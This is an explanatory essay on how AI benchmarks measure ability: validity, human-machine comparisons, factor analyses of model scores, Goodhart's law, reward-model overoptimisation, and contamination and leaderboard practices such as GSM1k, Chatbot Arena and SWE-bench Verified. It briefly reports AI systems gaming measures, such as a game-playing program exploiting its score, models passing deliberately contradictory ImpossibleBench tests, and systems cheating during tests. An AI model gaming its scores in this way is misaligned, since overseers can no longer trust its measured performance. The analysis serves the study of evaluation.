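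In the top two rows combined, about 59 per cent of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. A convenience sample is material that happens to be easy to get, such as an old exam. Bean and colleagues' example is AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

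Many rankings are doubtful because they are reported without statistical analysis. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 80 per cent has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so a two-point lead could easily be luck.

Two experts independently coded 46 of the review's papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so small differences between the shares mean little. The review does not cover benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

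*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites the review to support its view that missing evidence of validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That goes too far, because a designer who offers no justification may still have built a good test. But users then have to check the test themselves, and few will.

Branford and Kraft describe a recommendation from Hanna Wallach and colleagues to choose one definition of an ability, for a stated purpose, before writing any questions. "Mathematical ability" might mean getting correct results in an engineering program or solving problems the way people do, and the two definitions need different tests.

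Safety tests have similar faults. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that passed or failed. This scoring treats a rude reply and instructions for a weapon as equal failures. Yu and colleagues also warn that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm the model does.

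### The trouble with "general" benchmarks

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made a more radical criticism in 2021, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. He walks through rooms of oddly assorted objects to a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

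Raji and colleagues think that researchers are wrong to treat a limited set of examples as a test of general ability. Their main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, which researchers had treated as measures of progress towards general vision and general language understanding. Any dataset is finite and reflects where its makers found the material and what they considered worth labelling. The version of ImageNet that most researchers used has 1,000 categories, and more than 100 of them are breeds of dog, a share that no theory of vision justifies.

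Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tasks to a benchmark would not make it a measure of general ability, so they recommend using benchmarks only for specific, well-described tasks. They also recommend supplementing scores with other methods, such as studying a system's errors and testing particular behaviours.

Every exam is a sample. A driving test covers a tiny fraction of the world's roads, but it gives some evidence about driving on the rest because the examiner knows roughly what they are like and can choose a route with a roundabout, a hill and a school. Nobody has a comparable overview of all cognitive tasks, and Laird and colleagues had already conceded in 2009 that the field couldn't measure how diverse a set of tasks was. Raji and colleagues' criticism therefore applies to any battery that claims to cover general ability, though less strongly to one that reports separate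 results for defined abilities.

Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues take a less sweeping approach in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025). They start from the claim someone wants to make and work out what evidence it needs. They separate claims about a criterion, which testers can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which they can measure only indirectly. They also distinguish five kinds of validity, which the table applies to a model with a high score on GSM8K.

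| Claim | Kind of validity | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It can solve school word problems | Content | The problems represent the whole school syllabus |
| It would pass a particular school's exam | Criterion | GSM8K scores predict marks in that exam |
| It can reason | Construct | The score fits a theory of reasoning and agrees with other reasoning tests |
| It would do as well in Swahili | External | The result holds in new languages and settings |
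| Schools should use the score to choose a tutoring system | Consequential | Choosing this way helps pupils and does no serious harm |

The first row is enough for someone who only wants to mark worksheets. A battery of general abilities depends on the third row, for which evidence is hardest to collect. The criterion row also matters to employers, who want to know whether scores predict performance at work.

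### When people and machines take the same test

Comparing a system with people requires a further condition, measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in both groups. The earlier formula for a test score needs one more term to express it:

score = starting level + loading × ability + remainder

Strong invariance requires the starting level and the loading to be the same for both groups. People and systems with equal ability then get equal scores on average, so a difference in scores reflects a difference in ability.

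In a digit-span test, a tester reads out a list of digits and the person repeats it. Most adults can manage about seven, because they have to hold the digits in mind. A language model gets the list as text, and the whole list stays available while it answers, so it may only have to copy the digits, using little or no memory. If the model repeats 50 digits, it is better than people at repeating digits, but this doesn't show that it has seven times their memory. The same doubt applies to the working-memory scores of around 150 that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found for 2024 models.

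Haznitrama and colleagues give a more detailed example, a hidden-token task. A token is in one of eight boxes, and the player opens them one at a time. When the player finds it, the token moves to a box that hasn't held it before. The score is the share of tokens found, with a penalty for pointless moves such as reopening an empty box. Eleven people averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could look back at their earlier moves, so remembering was their main difficulty.

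The models could always look back, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest version with images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the images, although the text added no new information. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember information, while models struggle to manipulate information they already have. They accept that their version isn't fully equivalent to the human test, but maintain that it still measures the manipulation part of working memory. GPT-5's improvement raises some doubt about that, since the model may just have had trouble reading the images.

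The pattern puzzles show a clearer failure of invariance. People solved about 81 per cent of them when shown pictures but only 43 per cent when shown strings of symbols, while the models did better with symbols. The two human figures come from different groups, one of only nine people, but the gap is large. If pictures are easier for people and harder for models, no single scale of question difficulty can fit both.

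*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues against treating a model's score on a human test as equivalent to a person's without first checking invariance. Researchers would check it by estimating the terms of the formula separately for people and for models and comparing them. The paper's main example is a personality questionnaire. If invariance fails, either the questionnaire is flawed or personality works differently in models, if they have personalities at all.

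*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) presents as a theorem the claim that any general factor in language models comes from their training data, architecture, prompts and tokenization, and has nothing in common with the human one. It lists these causes but asserts the conclusion without proving it. The paper also calculates that eight models would all get perfect scores on a 50-question test by chance about once in 10¹²⁰ attempts, and treats such scores as a sign that the measurement has failed. The calculation assumes that the models guess every answer with a 50% chance of being right. If they know the answers, eight perfect scores are unsurprising and mean that the test is too easy.

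Others reply that a test can measure what a system does, whatever goes on inside it. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose profiling AI systems on traits such as how easily a user can talk them into a false belief. A system can have these traits without a human-like mind, as long as it behaves regularly under controlled conditions. Burnell and colleagues similarly ask how much an assistant remembers, regardless of where it stores its notes.

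This is a good reply as long as the conclusion stays close to the behaviour. "The model can repeat 50 digits from its prompt" is true and sometimes useful, and no fact about the model's mechanism could refute it. "The model has an excellent memory" is a prediction about other situations, such as whether it will recall next week what a customer said today. The mechanism matters for that prediction, because copying from a prompt stops working once the prompt is gone. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin themselves recognise part of the problem when they point out that a model may say "I may be wrong" without being any better at judging when it is.

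### Factor analyses of models' scores

Human categories of ability may not fit machines, so researchers can look for categories in AI models' own test scores, analyzing the models as they would human test-takers. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls this analogy between models and people "mathematical (rather than cognitive)", because the method only describes which scores vary together.

Kearns recounts that in 2023, before his work on DeepMind's taxonomy, Ryan Burnell and his colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The sample was very small, and the statistical fit fell below the usual standard.

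Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample, starting with 3,862 models and removing near-copies until 591 remained. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor explained 66 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50 per cent for people. Their planned model, with separate factors for reasoning, reading, specialist knowledge and mathematics, didn't produce an interpretable result. Besides the general factor, they found only one other factor, which combined reading with knowledge.

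The researchers suspected that the general factor was so strong partly because models don't get tired or distracted, and partly because the tests were similar to each other. None of the tests measured spatial ability, so the researchers avoided calling the factor "artificial general intelligence".

Later studies also found a dominant factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variance, though up to three factors are stronger than chance would produce. Haznitrama and colleagues found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that one factor explains 90 per cent of the variance among the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks.

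That last paper also claims that the general factor has weakened since developers introduced reasoning models. On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among those from the following months, and 64 per cent among those from September 2024 onwards. But the groups contain eight, seven and four models, and four is far too few to establish a change. Across all 22 models with scores on those four benchmarks, the factor explains 93 per cent.

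The paper's other evidence for specialisation is that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turn negative once the general factor is removed, with an average of −0.24. This is mostly an arithmetic effect of removing the factor. If a teacher subtracts each pupil's average from that pupil's five marks, a pupil who is above that average in one subject must be below it in at least one other. With five equally weighted and equally variable tests, the correlations must average −0.25, whatever the pupils' abilities. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights, so an average of −0.24 is not evidence of specialisation. The pairs that remain positive are more interesting, but they too depend on only 19 models.

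### General ability or general improvement

A strong common factor could mean that models use a general ability on every test, or that developers improved several unrelated abilities at the same time. Suppose six models come in three sizes, and translation and arithmetic use entirely separate parts of each model.

| Model | Size | Translation | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 30 | 10 |
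| B | Small | 20 | 20 |
| C | Medium | 60 | 40 |
| D | Medium | 50 | 50 |
| E | Large | 90 | 70 |
| F | Large | 80 | 80 |

Translation and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.92, and a single component explains 96 per cent of the variance, but only because larger models do better at both. Among models of the same size, those that translate better are always worse at arithmetic.

Kearns argues that this explains much of the general factor in real models. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. A standard analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the factors jointly explained and was related to model size, measured by the number of parameters (adjustable values). When he included size in the analysis and allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve, the dominant factor split into two large factors, with 41 and 36 per cent,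 and a smaller one.

His results weaken this explanation. When he used the S-shaped curve but left out size, he got almost the same split, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and the adjustment for size made little difference. His method also predicted scores on new tasks slightly better than an existing method, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

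A simpler check is to remove the effect of size or date and see how much correlation remains.

| Study | What was removed | Average correlation before | Average correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Number of parameters | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | Release date | 0.82 | 0.71 |

In the second study, the largest component still explained 77 per cent of the variance after the adjustment, down from 90 per cent. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, so if the relationship is linear, size accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variance in that factor. Size and date clearly contribute, but neither explains everything.

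That still doesn't establish a general ability. Two models of the same size and date can differ in the amount and quality of their training text and in their developers' skill, all of which could raise many scores together. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified versions of the same few originals, so 4,395 models provide much less independent evidence than 4,395 people would.

Researchers could learn more from an experiment that trains copies of one model on extra material for a single ability, such as arithmetic, and tests whether unrelated scores also improve. If scores on spatial puzzles and reading improved even though the extra material contained nothing about either, that would be evidence that the abilities have something in common. If only arithmetic improved, the common factor would seem more likely to reflect developers working on all the abilities at once.

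A system could have a real general ability and still be below human level. Ilić and Gignac note that people show a general factor at every level of ability, and weak models can too. Factor analysis also misses any ability in which the models don't differ, as it does with people. If every model in a sample scored zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, that wouldn't weaken the general factor.

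## Why optimising a proxy metric can leave the ability behind

A test can measure an ability well until people start working to raise the score. A teacher who gives a surprise spelling test of 20 words finds out roughly how well her class can spell. If she announces the words a week ahead, most pupils will learn those 20 words and few others, so their marks will improve much more than their spelling.

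The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, while writing about monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came about two decades later. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trace the modern form to Keith Hoskin in 1996.

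The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart's wording is about the measure, but Campbell's law also covers damage to the activity, as when a school replaces lessons with practice papers.

A measure can remain good after it becomes a target, so the popular wording of Goodhart's law is too strong. If a teacher announces that she will draw the 20 words for a spelling test at random from the whole dictionary, her pupils can prepare only by learning to spell, and the test still measures how well they spell.

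### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The regressional mechanism is the simplest. A company trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score on a 200-question test. The winner is probably better than average, but it was probably also lucky with the questions, so its score overstates its ability.

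In the extremal mechanism, selection reaches scores so high that the usual relationship between score and ability no longer holds. Among ordinary readers, those who read faster often understand more, but a tester who selects the very fastest will get people who skim. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between these two mechanisms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

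The causal mechanism requires somebody to intervene, not just select. Suppose pupils' marks on two exams are correlated, partly because some pupils are better at taking exams. If a teacher trains the whole class in exam technique, pupils will differ less in this skill, and marks on one exam will predict marks on the other less well. The teacher could also raise the marks by altering them, without teaching anybody anything.

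The adversarial mechanism operates when someone knows the measure and has different aims from the people who rely on it. A school paid according to its pass rate can stop entering its weakest pupils for the exam. An AI company that knows which benchmark its customers look at can train its model on close copies of the questions.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is reasonable, since a system can get the top score partly by luck without the relationship between score and ability collapsing. But anyone who chooses systems by their scores still has to allow for luck.

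The cause is also easy to misdiagnose. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap* that each category requires evidence of its mechanism, because symptoms alone can't identify the category. Suppose the company's winning version does worse on new questions of equal difficulty. If luck was the only cause, a version picked at random should score about the same on the old and new questions. If all 20 versions do worse on the new ones, there must be another cause, such as old questions in the training data.

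### How much of a high score is luck

The regressional effect can be calculated. Suppose that

score = ability + error

with all three measured from their averages. Ability and error are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best estimate of ability is then the score multiplied by a constant, which is the covariance of ability and score divided by the variance of the score. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads, and covariance measures how far two quantities vary together.

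1. Error is unrelated to ability, so the covariance of ability and score is just var(ability).
2. The variance of the score is var(ability) + var(error).
3. For a score of *s*, the expected ability is therefore

s × var(ability) ÷ (var(ability) + var(error))

If ability and error have equal variances, their distributions are identical, so on average each contributes half of a score's distance from the mean. A score 2 above the mean therefore implies an ability only 1 above it, and the other 1 is luck.

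The fraction in this formula is the test's reliability. The elementary mathematics test in Ilić and Gignac's study had a reliability of 0.74, so a model that scored 10 points above average would have an expected advantage of only 7.4 points.

Gao and colleagues prove the same formula and note that, under these assumptions, expected ability always rises with the score. The highest scorer is therefore still the best choice, although it will probably be worse than its score suggests. Retesting it on new questions gives a fairer estimate, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over.

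### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors almost never occur in a normal distribution. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

The table uses a rare software fault as a simple stand-in for heavy-tailed error. Ability and ordinary errors each have a variance of 1, but in one test run in a thousand the fault replaces the ordinary error with a random amount between −10 and 10.

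| Score | Expected ability, ordinary errors only | Expected ability, with rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

If ordinary errors were the only source of error, a score of 8 would be extremely rare, so a system that scores 8 has almost certainly benefited from the fault. Its expected ability is close to average, and a system that scored 4 would be a much better choice.

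*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error in a score is independent of ability and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected ability of the selected systems eventually falls back to the average for all systems as a tester raises the score needed for selection. The paper also proves that if the error instead has a light enough tail and ability has no upper limit, expected ability keeps rising without limit.

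El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied how well a score still ranks the systems that remain after selection. An overall correlation of 0.99 between score and ability would be excellent for any test. Their rule of thumb implies that, with normally distributed errors, such a score remains useful until the tester selects roughly the top one in 50 billion. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than ability has, selecting fewer than about the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

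They also describe a worse case, in which the size of the errors depends on ability. If the least able systems have the largest errors, a tester who selects for extreme scores will end up with those systems.

In AI, huge errors often result from exploits. Kwa and colleagues mention a program that got a high score in a racing game without completing the course. A percentage score can't exceed 100, which limits the damage, but points in a game may have no limit. Some of Kwa and colleagues' results require the error to be independent of the true value, and they concede that this is probably not the case in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without that assumption.

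### Practice that pays better than learning

Luck aside, developers also spend time and money on raising scores. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. Paying for the measured part can draw effort away from the rest. One of their examples was paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores.

A similar simple model shows how far a test score can diverge from ability. In it, a developer can add *a* units of ability and *t* units of practice that helps only on this test. Each unit of practice adds *k* points to the score.

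rise in score = a + kt

cost = (a² + t²) ÷ 2

Because of the squares, each further unit costs more than the one before. The developer maximises the rise in score minus the cost. A little more ability adds 1 point per unit and costs *a* per unit, so the developer adds it until *a* = 1. A little more practice adds *k* points per unit and costs *t* per unit, so the developer stops at *t* = *k*. The score then rises by 1 + *k*².

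| Points per unit of practice (*k*) | Rise in score | Rise in ability | Share due to ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Ability's share of the gain falls quickly because a better shortcut yields more points per unit of effort and attracts more effort. An outsider who doesn't know *k* can't tell how much of a 10-point rise comes from ability. Testing the system on new questions that the practice doesn't help with would show a rise of only 1 point.

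In this version, practice doesn't reduce the amount of ability the developer adds, but with a fixed budget it does. Suppose the budget limits the developer to a² + t² = 1, which is enough for one unit of ability and no practice. If *k* is 3, the developer gets the highest score by adding 0.32 units of ability and 0.95 of practice. The score rises by 3.2 instead of 1, but ability rises by only about a third as much as it would have without practice, which is the kind of damage Campbell had in mind.

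### Training against a model of human preferences

Researchers have directly measured how a score and its target diverge during training. Developers often train chat assistants on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. These scores are a proxy for people's judgement.

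Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in 2022 with models based on GPT-3. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised for a proxy's score and checked the results with the gold model.

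They used two methods. In best-of-*n*, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers. The researchers measured how far either method had moved the answers from the original model's, using a statistical quantity called KL divergence. With *d* as its square root, these curves fitted the gold scores:

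best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

*R* is the gain in gold score. The constants α and β depend on the proxy; α describes the early gain and β the later loss. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-*n* curve returns to its starting level at twice the distance at which it peaks, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 2.7 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

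Take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a gain of 0.90, which is already most of the maximum. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers, then falls to 1.16 with 60,000, so this much extra selection makes the chosen answers slightly worse.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A single sampled answer rambled about mussels and clams. The proxy's top choice out of 10 answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. Its top choice out of 100 described a tornado and scored 0.90 with the proxy but −0.34 with the gold model. Its top choice out of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Individual prompts don't follow the average curve closely. The gold model was also imperfect, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge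 that their experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline in gold score mainly to extremal failure, because random error in the proxy score would have slowed the rise without reversing it. In an extremal failure, for example, a reward model might learn to prefer length because longer answers are usually better in its training data. Optimisation then produces answers much longer than any in that data, and the extra length no longer helps.

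Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. By 2025, models were passing many of ImpossibleBench's deliberately contradictory tests.

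*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The curve from reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4 as the judge, so overoptimisation persisted without a separate reward model. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails, which may be one reason preference training has worked as well as it has. Other researchers have reduced overoptimisation by combining several reward models, but haven't eliminated it.

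Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000, and found that the peak gain rises linearly with √(log M). In their theory, the achievable gain depends on the smaller of two quantities, the permitted KL divergence and the logarithm of the amount of data. Optimising much further than the data can support risks making the answers worse.

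If the pattern continued, it would take about 1.2 billion comparisons to repeat the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on log *M* fits almost as well and gives 150 million. By either estimate, collecting more preferences would improve the proxy only slowly.

### A proxy that brought the abilities with it

The popular wording of Goodhart's law fits badly with the way language models acquired their abilities. Developers first train a model to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The penalty is 0.7 if the model gave that word a 50 per cent chance, and 4.6 if it gave it a 1 per cent chance. Training reduces the average penalty.

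Predicting the next word of an existing document is rarely useful in itself. But in 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which they had trained only to do this, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt. It got every two-digit addition in their test right, and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. They searched the training text for the three-digit additions and found fewer than 1 per cent of them, so the model couldn't simply have memorised the answers.

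A model can reduce its penalty at first with simple tricks, such as learning which words are common and which tend to follow each other, but these soon stop yielding gains. To predict the end of "Add 17 to 26 and you get", a model must have memorised the sum or be able to compute it. Predicting the English translation that follows a French sentence requires some knowledge of French, and predicting a chess player's next move requires some skill at chess. No single shortcut works for all of these. The collection is also too large to memorise in full, and training uses most passages only once or a few times, so each new passage is close to a fresh test.

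Next-word prediction shows that developers can optimise a proxy very hard and still get abilities they never measured, but it has limits. Text contains mistakes, and a good predictor learns to reproduce common ones. The task doesn't require a model to remember previous conversations. Developers also needed preference training to turn these predictors into helpful assistants, which added a second, more fragile proxy. And next-word prediction is famous because it worked, so it doesn't show how often a proxy chosen in advance will succeed.

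### When the score and the ability rise together

Varied tasks make test-specific practice less profitable. In the effort model, suppose that a battery averages *n* tests, that ability helps on all of them, and that each kind of practice helps on only one. The developer still adds one unit of ability, but each kind of practice now raises the average by only *k* ÷ *n* per unit, so that is how much of it the developer adds. The average score rises by

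1 + k² ÷ n

With *k* = 3, ability accounts for 10 per cent of the rise on a single test, 53 per cent on a battery of ten and 92 per cent on a battery of a hundred. Next-word prediction resembles a battery with an enormous number of tests.

This works only if the tests have different shortcuts. If every test is multiple choice and the longest option is usually right, picking the longest option raises all the scores, and adding more tests of the same kind won't help. The calculation also depends on all the tests sharing an ability. If hearing and arithmetic are separate, a developer has to improve each of them, and improving one won't raise every score.

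Shortcuts also need to be rare or hard to exploit. Because *k* is squared in the formula, halving the value of practice helps as much as quadrupling the number of tests. Designers can look for shortcuts by giving the test to a program that uses only one, such as always picking the longest option. If the program scores well, they need to rewrite the questions.

Fresh items stop a system from getting points by remembering old answers. They also correct for luck when a developer has chosen the best of many versions. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin compare public benchmarks to human exams whose questions have leaked, and recommend scenarios that software generates anew and adapts to the system's behaviour. But if a generator changes only the names and numbers in a question, the method of solving it stays the same. Developers can train on similar questions, as they may have done with the ARC puzzles,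 so some fresh items must also be of a kind the developer hasn't seen.

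## What happened to benchmarks that developers optimised for

Researchers can also use new questions to estimate how far an old score was inflated. If a model scores 80 per cent on the old test and 74 per cent on new questions of equal difficulty, about six points came from something specific to the old questions. This comparison has to wait until someone writes the new questions, and it won't catch every problem. A score can also mislead because the developer picked the best of many attempts, the answer key is wrong, or the system cheated during the test.

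### A fresh copy of GSM8K

By June 2024 the best models scored over 95 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that many people treated as a test of reasoning. The problems had been public since 2021, so models could have seen them in training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) checked for this with GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8K.

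The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers, who worked at the data company Scale AI, took care to match their difficulty. Human writers, working without a language model, looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved it without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the researchers then dropped 170 of those to make the answers similar in size to GSM8K's.

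People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five were right 21.8 per cent of the time, barely above the 20 per cent expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two models that predate GSM8K also scored about the same on both. Harder questions are therefore unlikely to be the reason if a newer model did much worse on GSM1k.

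The largest drops were about 8 percentage points. Almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new GSM1k problems, which is a sign of overfitting. An overfitted model has adapted to a test's questions more than to the skill they require. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

The leading developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of their training data, or their models may have been able to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. This reasoning is sensible, but it relies on a single model.

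Memorised questions explain only part of the drop. A model that has memorised a text should assign it a high probability, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops in score, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, assigned the questions a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model, which may have passed on the correct reasoning for GSM8K problems without the problems themselves. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but hardly overfitted.

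A developer can also overfit without training on any of the test questions, by collecting similar questions or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on the test. Searching the training data for copies of the questions would not detect either practice.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

Memorising questions is little help on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write their own. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then estimates each model's strength from all the votes, using a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. In the version with the scale familiar from chess ratings, the chance that model A beats model B is

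P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

where A and B are the models' scores. A lead of 17 points means winning about 52 per cent of votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

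To see how much luck could affect a score, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a gap of this size is unsurprising. But a developer who published only the higher score would have gained those places without improving the model. If these are 95 per cent margins, the best of ten identical copies would score on average about 17 points above the model's true level, and the best of 27 about 22 points above it.

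Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Nine models ranked between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. The paper's simulations are harder to use because one passage gives the gain as about 100 points from ten versions and another as about 50 points from 20.

LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It thanked the researchers and promised improvements but disputed several claims, including the share of the site's data that goes to open models. The paper had put the share for open-source models at 8.8 per cent, while Arena puts the share for open models at 40.9. The figures differ mostly because the two sides count different models as open. The current version of the paper gives 8.9 per cent to fully open-source models and 29.7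 per cent to models that developers release for download without everything needed to rebuild them. The total, 38.6 per cent, is close to Arena's figure.

The operators' answer about private testing was that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. This disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, because a developer can still test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score.

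The policy does help with luck, since a released model's lucky early votes count for less as it collects more. It's also legitimate to use a test to find out which version people prefer. But a version that won because it suits this site's visitors in particular, for example in its style, will keep winning there however many votes it collects, even if it is no better at anything else.

Developers can also train models to appeal to those visitors. Singh and colleagues trained models on a fixed budget with different shares of data from the site. When the share rose from zero to 70 per cent, the win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The extra data had limited benefit on other tasks. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, so they could train on far more of it if they chose to.

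Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this in the paper, and the experiment with identical copies would be easy for others to repeat.

### Questions with the wrong answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The model reads a description of a bug and must fix the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping those without serious problems.

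The checking left many faulty tasks in the benchmark. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent).

In 49 tasks, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

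The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3, a strong model, often failed. Tasks that reject correct answers are especially likely to be in that group. The 82 faulty tasks are 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because tasks with tests that accept incorrect fixes would mostly be among those that o3 passed, which the audit didn't cover.

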